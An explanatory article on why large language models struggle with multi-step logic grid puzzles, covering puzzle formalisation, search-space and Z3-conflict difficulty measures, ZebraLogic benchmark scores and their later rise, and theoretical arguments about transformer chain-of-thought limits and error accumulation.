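# Why large language models fail at multi-step logic puzzles: scaling limits, training gaps and the case for symbolic solvers

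## How logic grid puzzles work and how their difficulty is measured

A logic grid puzzle, also called a zebra puzzle, consists of a row of houses, a few categories such as names, drinks and pets, and a list of clues. The solver has to work out which value from each category belongs to which house, and the clues allow exactly one answer. The most famous example appeared in the magazine *Life International* in December 1962. It had five houses, and readers had to find who drinks water and who owns the zebra. People often credit it to Albert Einstein, but there is no evidence that he wrote it.

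Computer scientists compared search algorithms on logic grid puzzles for decades, and they now use the puzzles to test large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs can solve small puzzles but fail more often on larger ones. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study, tested a range of models on 1,000 puzzles of 25 sizes and found that accuracy fell steeply with size. Some researchers attribute the failures to limits in the models themselves, and others to a lack of the right training. A third group thinks models should hand this kind of search to a symbolic solver, a program that finds solutions by exact rules.

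### A three-house puzzle

Lin and colleagues illustrate the format with three houses, numbered from left to right. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them. One of the three drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. In slightly shortened form, the clues are:

1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
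4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

Somebody lives to the left of the milk drinker (clue 4), so the milk drinker cannot live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. Eric lives there (clue 2), and the cook lives next door in house 2. Arnold cannot live in house 1 and Eric lives in house 3, so Arnold is the cook in house 2 and drinks water. Peter therefore lives in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer cannot live in house 1 and the cook lives in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

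| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

### Clues as constraints

The puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem: a set of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints that the values must satisfy together. Here each of the nine cells in the grid is a variable. One group of constraints comes from the set-up, since every name, drink and hobby appears exactly once. The clues supply the rest, and each one translates into a formula:

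- Clue 1 becomes Name(1) ≠ Arnold.
- Clue 2 becomes: for every house k, Name(k) = Eric if and only if Drink(k) = milk.
- Clue 4 becomes: for k = 1 and k = 2, if Hobby(k) = cooking, then Drink(k+1) = milk.

The formula for clue 4 places no condition on a cook in house 3, although a human reader would see that the cook must have a neighbour on the right. Lin and colleagues note that the formal version needs such positional facts as extra constraints, in this case Hobby(3) ≠ cooking. Without this constraint, the puzzle has a second solution: Eric in house 1 with milk and gardening; Arnold in house 2 with water and photography; Peter in house 3 with tea and cooking. Anyone who translates a puzzle for a symbolic solver has to state such implicit facts correctly.

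Before any clues are applied, a puzzle with three houses and three attributes (names, drinks and hobbies) has 216 possible grids. The names can be assigned to the houses in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, as can the drinks and the hobbies, and the choices are independent, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. For N houses and M attributes the number is (N!)^M, which researchers call the search space size. It grows very fast, especially with the number of houses. Adding a fourth attribute to this puzzle raises it to 1,296, while adding a fourth house instead raises it to 13,824. ZebraLogic's puzzles go up to six houses and six attributes, and those in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) go up to eight houses and ten attributes.

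| Houses × attributes | Possible assignments | ZebraLogic size group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | Small |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | Small |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | Medium |
| 4 × 5 | 8.0 × 10^6 | Large |
| 5 × 5 | 2.5 × 10^10 | X-Large |
| 6 × 6 | 1.4 × 10^17 | X-Large |
| 8 × 10 | 1.1 × 10^46 | beyond the benchmark |

A computer that tested a billion grids a second would need more than four years to check every possible six-by-six assignment. People don't solve the puzzles that way, because good deductions rule out most grids without checking them individually. Hugging Face's *ZebraLogic* (2024), a post that introduced an early version of the benchmark, reports that one of the benchmark's makers took about a minute and a half to solve a three-by-three puzzle and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a four-by-four. The search space grows about 1,500-fold between those two sizes, while the solving time grew perhaps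 tenfold, though these are one person's informal timings.

### When a guess has to be undone

The three-house puzzle yields to forward deduction. Each step follows from the clues and the cells already filled, and nothing later overturns it. Other puzzles run dry partway. Take three houses again, with the same names and drinks but no hobbies, and these clues:

- There is exactly one house between Eric and the milk drinker.
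- Peter lives somewhere to the left of the water drinker.
- Peter does not drink milk.

The first clue puts Eric and the milk at opposite ends of the row but doesn't determine which end each is at. The second rules out Peter in house 3 and water in house 1. After that, no single clue settles or rules out anything more, and the solver has to make an assumption and work out what follows from it.

Suppose Eric lives in house 1. Then the milk is in house 3, and the water, which cannot be in house 1, must be in house 2. Peter lives to the left of the water, so he would have to be in house 1, where Eric already lives. The supposition is therefore false, and everything derived from it must be discarded. So Eric lives in house 3 and the milk is in house 1. Peter does not drink milk, so he lives in house 2. The water is then in house 3 with Eric, which leaves Arnold in house 1 with the milk and Peter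 with the tea.

This procedure, called backtracking, is harder than deduction because the solver must remember which entries depend on the guess and erase exactly those if the guess fails. *BeyondBench* (2025) illustrates the difference with a case study of a Sudoku grid with 45 empty cells. The standard version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, filled 12 cells correctly by eliminating candidates, but its final answer broke the rules in eight places. A version trained to reason at length filled 28 correctly, then lost track of the grid when it had to backtrack. This case covers only one puzzle and a small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

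### Counting conflicts

Search space size doesn't account for the clues, so Lin and colleagues added a measure based on Z3, a widely used program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Z3 assigns a value and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new constraint against the combination of choices that caused it, then backtracks. Each contradiction counts as one conflict. A puzzle with zero conflicts usually needs only forward deduction, and a high count means a lot of backtracking.

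The count depends partly on which guess the solver happens to try first. In the puzzle above, a program that first tries Eric in house 1 hits a contradiction, while one that first tries him in house 3 goes straight to the solution. Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the counts.

The two measures can rank puzzles in opposite orders. The puzzle with Eric at one end of the row has only 36 possible assignments but requires a guess, while the worked example has 216 and can be solved without one. A large grid can likewise be easy if most of its clues name a house outright, and a smaller one can be hard if it is built from loose relations, such as "next to" or "somewhere to the left of". Neither measure fully captures difficulty. Z3 conflicts measure the work of one program using one strategy, and a person or a language model may have trouble at different steps. *MultiZebraLogic*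 (2025), for example, adds red herrings to its puzzles, which give the solver more to read but leave (N!)^M unchanged.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, sorted clue types into 12 difficulty levels by how little each would reveal about the solution if it were the only clue. They then tested open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 4,250 new puzzles. Llama 3.3-70B, the best of them, filled 57% of cells correctly at the lowest level and 31% at the highest. Beyer and Reed concluded that the number of items in the puzzle mattered most. Some of the harder clue types only fit on larger grids, so part of the drop across levels is probably due to puzzle size.

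### What NP-complete means

Checking a finished grid is easy because it only takes one pass through the clues. Finding the grid can be much harder, and Lin and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class, because a program can quickly translate every other NP problem into it. A fast general method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every NP problem, including colouring a map with three colours and satisfying a Boolean formula. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and this question, called P versus NP, was still open in December 2026.

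NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as puzzles grow without limit, so it does not make any particular puzzle hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that P and NP could differ while existing solvers still work well on the problems people care about. Sudoku's general form is also NP-complete, yet *G-RRM* (2026) reports that Glucose, a solver for Boolean formulas (a SAT solver), took a median of about 0.35 milliseconds on ordinary nine-by-nine grids. Plain backtracking took about 20 milliseconds and was too inefficient for larger grids.

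The program that generates ZebraLogic's puzzles relies on this speed. It fills a grid at random, lists every true clue about it, and removes clues one at a time. After each removal, a SAT solver checks that the remaining clues still allow only one solution. The process stops when removing any clue would allow a second solution. An exact solver has therefore processed every puzzle in the benchmark many times before any language model attempts it.

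### How a language model takes the test

An LLM reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. The model produces its answer one token at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, it does more computation on the puzzle, and the text also records the cells it has filled so far.

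A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Developers often hide most of that chain from the user. OpenAI's models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*.

Those tokens count towards the output budget, the largest number of tokens a model may write in one answer. A model can use up the whole budget on reasoning and stop before giving a visible answer. Budgets vary a lot between experiments. Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) per call on ZebraLogic and 30,720 on their larger puzzles.

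Lin and colleagues suggest that because the problem is NP-complete, the number of reasoning tokens a model of fixed size needs may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. This concern is reasonable for the worst cases, provided P and NP differ. For the puzzles in a given benchmark, the number of tokens needed depends on how much backtracking the puzzles require.

Researchers score answers by puzzle accuracy, the share of puzzles with every cell correct, and cell accuracy, the share of individual cells that are correct. An answer that swaps Peter and Arnold in the three-house solution has seven of nine cells correct, but the puzzle counts as failed. The gap between the two scores widens as puzzles get larger. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) found puzzle accuracy near zero for most models on four-by-four grids, although the same models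 got parts of the large grids right.

Cell accuracy can also be misleading. In a puzzle with N houses, a model that ignores the clues and places each value once at random will get 1/N of the cells right on average, or half with two houses and a fifth with five. An answer that groups the values correctly but puts every group in the wrong house can score zero, though *MultiZebraLogic* found that this rarely happens.

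### Why generated puzzles suit the question

Most tests of reasoning mix several abilities. A wrong answer to a hard physics problem, for example, may come from a missing fact rather than faulty reasoning. A logic grid puzzle contains nearly all the information needed to solve it. Researchers can adjust its size in small steps without changing the rules, which lets them plot accuracy against difficulty, and a program can check every answer exactly. The puzzles also stand in for practical tasks with the same underlying structure, among which Skaisgiris and colleagues list scheduling, planning, resource allocation and configuration.

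Logic grid puzzles are mostly, but not completely, separate from outside knowledge. *Evaluating Implicit Biases* compared puzzles whose solutions fit social stereotypes with puzzles whose solutions went against them. The few models that still solved some four-by-four puzzles did so mostly when the solution fit a stereotype. The logic of those puzzles was no easier, so the wording must have helped.

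The other risk is that models may have memorized the famous puzzles, which is why researchers generate new ones. Beyer and Reed replaced the categories in the five-house "Einstein" puzzle, whose solution is on many websites, but kept its logical structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original but did little better than random placement when all five categories were replaced.

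## What ZebraLogic found and how its scores have moved since

Lin and colleagues posted their ZebraLogic paper in February 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They found that making a model bigger does little to prevent the collapse in accuracy on large puzzles. Also that July, Alibaba released a model that solved 95% of the benchmark's puzzles.

### The benchmark

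ZebraLogic's puzzles have two to six houses and two to six attributes, which makes 25 grid sizes. Lin and colleagues generated 40 puzzles of each size. The attributes come from a pool of 25 categories, such as nationality, hair colour and phone model, and every puzzle includes the residents' names.

The full list of clues that the generator whittles down draws on these types:

- A value belongs to a particular house (Peter lives in house 2).
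- Two values share a house (the gardener drinks tea).
- Two values do not share a house (Arnold does not drink milk).
- One value is directly to the left or right of another.
- Two values are next to each other, in either order.
- One value is somewhere to the left or right of another.
- Exactly one house, or exactly two, lies between two values.

The puzzle generator removes clues at random, but the simplest types are the most likely to be removed. A clue that names someone's house outright is therefore more likely to go than one that only rules something out. Puzzles have 10.4 clues on average, with a median of 9. No clue is redundant, so a model that overlooks one can produce a grid that fits all the others and is still wrong.

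Lin and colleagues sorted the sizes into four groups by search space.

| Group | Possible assignments | Sizes (houses × attributes) | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 10^3 | 2×2 to 2×6, 3×2, 3×3, 4×2 | 320 |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 3×4 to 3×6, 4×3, 4×4, 5×2, 6×2 | 280 |
| Large | 10^6 to 10^10 | 4×5, 4×6, 5×3, 5×4, 6×3 | 200 |
| X-Large | over 10^10 | 5×5, 5×6, 6×4, 6×5, 6×6 | 200 |

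The overall score is the percentage of the 1,000 puzzles that a model solves, and most of those puzzles are in the two easier groups, Small and Medium. A model that solved every puzzle in those groups and no others would score 60%.

Lin and colleagues gave each model one worked example, with three houses and two attributes, and asked for its reasoning and grid in a fixed format. For nearly all models they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and took one answer per puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did not allow this, so they ran it three times and kept the best result, which may have raised its score slightly relative to the other models.

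### Scores in early 2025

Reasoning models scored far higher than the others. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download, solved 78.7%. Among models without reasoning training, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 36.2%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the largest openly available model in that group with 405 billion parameters, solved 32.6%.

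| Model | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| o1-mini | 59.7 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
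| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.9 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1 | 58.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Puzzle accuracy in per cent.*

Every model in the table did worse with each step up in size, but the drop came at different sizes. Llama-3.1-405B did well on Small puzzles but solved none of the 200 X-Large ones. R1 was slightly better than o1 up to Medium size but fell behind on larger puzzles, solving 57 of the X-Large ones to o1's 85. According to Lin and colleagues, most models begin to struggle at about 10^7 possible assignments, or 20 Z3 conflicts. They called the steep fall the "curse of complexity".

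o1's cell accuracy was 78.7%, lower than its puzzle accuracy, even though every cell in a solved puzzle is correct. This is probably because the cell score pools the cells of all puzzles, so failures on larger puzzles count more. X-Large puzzles are a fifth of the benchmark but contain 36% of its cells. GPT-4o's cell accuracy was 50.3%. The puzzles it solved completely can account for only about 18 of those 50 points, so most of its correct cells were in grids that were partly wrong.

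The models ranked in a similar order on ZebraLogic and on tests of mathematics and competitive programming. Their order on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was less similar. GPT-4o mini ranked slightly above Llama-3.1-405B there, but it solved only 20.1% of the logic puzzles, while Llama solved 32.6%.

### Larger models

Lin and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models of different sizes. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy on Small puzzles from 39.4% to 81.3% and on Medium puzzles from 0.7% to 22.5%. Accuracy on Large puzzles rose from zero to 1.5%, and on X-Large puzzles it stayed at zero. They concluded that a bigger model helps while the search space is below roughly 10^6 assignments and makes little difference beyond that.

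The larger Llama models did fill in more of the grid correctly, however. Cell accuracy rose from 13.7% for the smallest of the three in the table to 28.0% for the next and 45.8% for the largest.

The Llama comparison also covers only models without reasoning training. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini solved 12.0% of X-Large puzzles and o1 solved 42.5%. If o1 is the larger network, as the names suggest, size may matter more for a model that reasons at length. This is weak evidence, because the two may also differ in how OpenAI trained them.

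### Many attempts at the same puzzle

A model that picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probability, can give a different answer on each run. Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o and compared several ways of choosing among them. They also asked the model to check its own work.

| Method (GPT-4o) | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
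| One answer | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Best of 128, chosen by someone who knows the solution | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| Majority vote among 32 | 38.0 | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a reward model | 33.9 | 77.8 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| One round of self-checking | 33.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-checking after being told if the answer is right | 34.8 | 83.8 | 24.6 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

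*Puzzle accuracy in per cent.*

If a puzzle counts as solved when any of the 128 answers is right, GPT-4o's score more than doubles to 69.1%, close to o1-preview's 71.4%. But practical methods for picking out the right answer recovered little of this gain. Majority voting, which rated each answer by how often its cells appeared in the others and kept the highest-rated one, reached 38.0% with 32 answers and 37.6% with 128. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, did worse than voting even though it topped a public ranking of such models.

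Voting helps when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. On a puzzle that GPT-4o solves once in fifty attempts, the correct grid is one among dozens of wrong ones and has little chance of winning the vote. Because each ZebraLogic puzzle has only one solution, a judge that didn't know the solution could still find it by checking each grid against the clues. Lin and colleagues didn't test such a checker, which would need either formalized clues or a model that reads them reliably.

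Even with a perfect judge to pick out any correct answer from 128 attempts, GPT-4o solved only 49.0% of Large puzzles and 7.0% of X-Large puzzles. In one attempt, it solved 2.5% of Large puzzles. If every Large puzzle had offered that same chance on each attempt, about 96% (1 − 0.975^128) would have been solved at least once. The successes must have clustered in some puzzles, while on others GPT-4o had almost no chance however often it tried.

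Repeated sampling also used many tokens. GPT-4o wrote about 544 tokens per answer, so 128 answers come to nearly 70,000. In a single attempt, o1-preview solved slightly more puzzles with an average of about 5,750 tokens, including its hidden reasoning.

### Longer reasoning and self-checking

The biggest gains came from models that reason at length before answering. On average, o1-preview produced 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle and o1-mini 5,145, around ten times the length of GPT-4o's answers. For o1-preview, token use grew with puzzle difficulty, measured in Z3 conflicts, at roughly 400 hidden tokens per conflict up to about 20 conflicts, then flattened above 30.

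Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview had reached the limit of how much reasoning a model of its size can do, but the measurements don't settle this. OpenAI's training may not have rewarded longer chains of reasoning, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden text to find out why the model stops. Wrong answers tended to come with more hidden tokens than right ones, probably because harder puzzles lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

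On puzzles with more than about 10^5 possible assignments, GPT-4o wrote more visible reasoning than the o1 models and still failed. GPT-4o and o1 were also trained differently, and Lin and colleagues did not vary the length of reasoning within either model. Their data therefore show that a model trained to reason at length does much better, but not how much of the improvement comes from the extra tokens.

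ZebraLogic also examined o1's visible explanations. On small and medium puzzles, o1-preview's steps were mostly complete. On larger ones, the explanations often had gaps, such as ruling out three of five houses for Bob and then placing him in a fourth without mentioning the fifth. ChatGPT's summaries of the hidden reasoning were more informative and showed signs that o1 noticed contradictions, went back to the clues and revised earlier assumptions. The worked puzzle with Eric at one end of the row needs this kind of revision.

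To see if GPT-4o could do the same on request, Lin and colleagues sent a follow-up message saying that its answer might be wrong and asking it to find and correct any mistakes. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% after a second round. When the message instead stated truthfully whether the answer was right, accuracy still reached only 34.8%. GPT-4o therefore had trouble finding a better solution even when told that its first was wrong.

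### Two readings of the same results

Lin and colleagues draw two different conclusions. In the preprint's abstract, they write that the decline persists with larger models and more computation, "suggesting inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". In the published abstract, they call the constraints "fundamental". In the preprint's introduction, however, they attribute the failures partly to too little computation when answering, and they call for training models to reason step by step, for example with reinforcement learning.

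If the constraints are inherent, accuracy on X-Large puzzles should stay low until developers change something basic about the models, but if models only lack computation and training, the same general kind of model should improve quickly once it gets both.

The paper's data offer some support for each view. On X-Large puzzles, GPT-4o solved one out of 200 and o1 solved 85, a large improvement for a model that also generates text one token at a time. But o1 still failed on more than half, and the reasoning length of its preview version levelled off on the hardest puzzles. These data support the case for inherent limits less strongly, because one early reasoning model's ceiling is a poor guide to that of its successors. The abstract's use of the word "current" allows for later models doing better.

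### Scores since the paper

Alibaba's Qwen team raised the ZebraLogic score of its Qwen3-235B model from 37.7% in the April 2025 version to 95.0% in the July version. The April version ran without its thinking mode (a separate stretch of reasoning before the answer), and the July version has no such mode. Both versions have 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token, so the improvement probably came from training.

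The ZebraLogic score changed more than any other in Qwen's comparison. Over the same update, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 70.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 75.2% to 83.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

A model without a thinking mode can still reason at length in its visible answer, and ZebraLogic's instructions ask for reasoning along with the grid. Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for most queries to the July model, about thirty times what GPT-4o used per ZebraLogic puzzle, but does not report how many tokens the July model wrote on the benchmark.

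Two other models without a thinking mode also passed o1's 81.0% in Qwen's comparison. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 83.4%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 89.0%. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 52.6%, up from the 31.7% Lin and colleagues had measured.

The benchmark's official leaderboard lagged behind these announcements. When Skaisgiris and colleagues checked it on 13 June 2026, the top entry was OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, with 91.7% of puzzles and 95.7% of cells correct. That version of o3-mini dates from 31 January 2025, about the time of the ZebraLogic preprint, and was already ten points ahead of o1. A hybrid system that passes the clues to a symbolic solver has since reached 97.9%.

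LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results from developers, lists higher scores for plain models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, which accepts images as well as text, is first with 97.3%, followed by LongCat-Flash-Thinking, from the Chinese company Meituan, with 95.5%. The 97.3% is less well documented than the 95.0% that Qwen published for Qwen3-235B, because Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers around twenty text benchmarks for the model but not ZebraLogic.

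None of these scores is broken down by puzzle size, but the overall score implies a minimum for the largest puzzles. A model that scores 95.0% fails 50 of the 1,000 puzzles. Even if all 50 were X-Large, it would have solved 150 of the 200 puzzles in that group, or 75%.

| Model | Overall | X-Large, at least | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 97.3 | 86.5 | LLM Stats |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 95.5 | 77.5 | LLM Stats |
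| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 95.0 | 75.0 | Qwen |
| o3-mini (high) | 91.7 | 58.5 | Skaisgiris and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 89.0 | 45.0 | Qwen |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 83.4 | 17.0 | Qwen |

*Per cent of puzzles; the minimum assumes that the overall score counts whole puzzles, as in the original paper.*

Kimi K2 and every model that scored above it must have solved a larger share of X-Large puzzles than o1, which solved 42.5%. The steep fall that Lin and colleagues described did occur in the models they tested, but within months the best models no longer showed it at these sizes.

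### Newer models under a tight token limit

Skaisgiris and colleagues report scores by puzzle size for smaller open models, which they ran themselves with a limit of 4,096 output tokens per answer. With that limit, accuracy again falls as the puzzles get larger.

| Model | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.9 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 |
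| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 66.1 | 97.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 57.2 | 94.4 | 74.3 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.9 | 90.9 | 61.1 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.5 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Puzzle accuracy in per cent. The number in a name gives the parameters in billions.*

The small models are much better than their predecessors. Qwen3-4B Instruct solved twice as many puzzles as Llama-3.1-405B, including 85.7% of the Medium group against Llama's 22.5%. It has about a hundredth of Llama's parameters, so the improvement didn't come from size.

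The weakest result in the table belongs to Qwen3-30B Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Most failures by this model and by Qwen3-30B Instruct were probably answers that ran out of tokens before reaching a grid. This is a simpler explanation than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suspect, that long reasoning makes a reasoning model dwell on irrelevant details. If Qwen3-30B Thinking had earned no cells on the puzzles it failed, its cell accuracy would be roughly 20%, and the measured figure is 19.1%. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B Instruct gives 54%, and the measured figure is 54.3%. A wrong grid nearly always has some cells right by chance, so both models must have returned almost no wrong grids. In the original tests, by contrast, GPT-4o finished its grids but got parts of them wrong.

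Skaisgiris and colleagues also built ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes, and raised the token limit to 30,720. Qwen3-30B Thinking solved five, Qwen3-30B Instruct solved two, and Magistral Small and gpt-oss-20b solved none. Every answer from gpt-oss-20b hit the limit before it produced a solution. Qwen3-30B Instruct got 14.6% of the cells right, about what random placement would achieve.

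A high score on ZebraLogic does not guarantee the same result on similar puzzles from another source. Although o3-mini scored 91.7% on ZebraLogic, it solved 42% of the *MultiZebraLogic* puzzles with four houses, five attributes and five red herrings. GPT-4o mini solved 36% of puzzles with only two houses and three attributes. Across the sizes both models attempted, o3-mini led by an average of 47 percentage points, so the advantage of reasoning models carried over to the new puzzles.

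## The case that the limit lies in the models

Scores on ZebraLogic rose quickly during 2025, but accuracy still fell steeply when researchers made the puzzles larger or cut answers off after a few thousand tokens. One explanation is that the way language models compute works for short problems but breaks down on long ones. Supporters argue that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential reasoning per token, that small errors accumulate over a long chain of thought, and that models imitate familiar reasoning instead of following a procedure that works at any size.

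### Sequential work per token

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token collect information from the tokens before it. A layer processes all tokens in parallel, so a conclusion that depends on another must be computed in a later layer. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, and that number limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it writes the next token.

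In the three-house puzzle with Eric, Peter and Arnold, the solver has to place the milk drinker first, then Eric, then Arnold, then Peter. A model might manage a chain of deductions that short without writing out the intermediate steps. Larger puzzles tend to require longer chains, but a model's number of layers is fixed.

Computer scientists have turned this intuition into theorems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the earlier result that transformers answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve these problems with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of its length. Researchers believe that TC0 excludes directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path of one-way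 links leads from one point to another. Following a chain of "if this, then that" deductions is much the same task.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can do more when they write intermediate tokens, and that the gain depends on the number of tokens relative to the input length, n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not directed connectivity |
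| About n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of states can decide in one pass over the input |
| About n² | Also directed connectivity |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

*The negative results assume standard conjectures of complexity theory.*

The last row holds because a transformer can simulate a program by writing one token for each step of a simple abstract computer. Programs it can simulate include solvers for Horn satisfiability, which draw conclusions from rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Forward deduction in a logic grid puzzle uses rules like these, for example "if Eric is not in house 1 and not in house 2, he is in house 3". A transformer with enough room to write can therefore, in principle, solve every puzzle that needs no guessing. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial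 Problems* (2024) gives the same intuition, that the network's depth limits how much sequential work a model can do without written steps, while writing T steps lets it do T steps in sequence.

A transformer can also simulate a backtracking program, but its chain of thought may become very long. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary program needs only roughly t² + n² steps to compute whatever a transformer can with t chain-of-thought tokens on an input of length n. If every program needs exponentially many steps to solve some family of puzzles, the chain of thought must therefore grow exponentially too. This supports Lin and colleagues' concern about the hardest cases, but Z3 would also fail on those cases.

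The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use idealized parts, including a form of attention that divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), points out that small modelling choices like these can change the results significantly. It also notes that the theory allows inputs of any length, while real models can take in only a fixed amount, such as 256,000 tokens. Because the results concern growth without limit, nobody can use them to predict whether a given model will fail at puzzles with four houses or with forty.

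The fixed amount of sequential work per token is also a design choice. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the text through the same layers repeatedly before producing any output. With as many repetitions as a chain of thought has steps, they can carry out any deterministic computation that the chain of thought can.

The first argument applies strongly to models that answer briefly, and it explains why reasoning models did so much better on ZebraLogic. But it does little to explain why models that write long answers also fail, as GPT-4o did on the harder ZebraLogic puzzles.

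### Errors that accumulate

A model has more chances to make a mistake when it writes out a long deduction. If a solution takes n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p and never catches an error, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 0.37.

| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
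| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

*Probability of a fully correct solution.*

When errors are rare, p^n is close to e^(−n(1−p)), so the chance of success drops to one half after about 0.7/(1 − p) steps. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle chains about ten times as long. Under this formula, success falls steeply without any hard limit, and the fall should move to larger puzzles as models become more reliable.

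The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but real errors often come in groups. A model that misreads a clue will go wrong at every later step that uses it, while a model that reads all the clues correctly may have few other ways to fail. In 100 attempts of 100 steps each, a total of 100 errors would make p 0.99 on average. If the errors fall at random, about 37 attempts have none. If they come in groups of ten within the same attempt, at least 90 attempts have none. Dependence can also lower the success rate, because later steps may be harder when the model has more filled cells and discarded guesses to keep track of.

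Self-correction changes the result even more. If the model catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate at p = 0.99 falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Logic grid puzzles are well suited to self-correction because a wrong grid always breaks a clue or rule. A model that checked its grids perfectly and started afresh after each failure would raise its success rate from 37% to about 90% within five attempts, if the attempts were independent.

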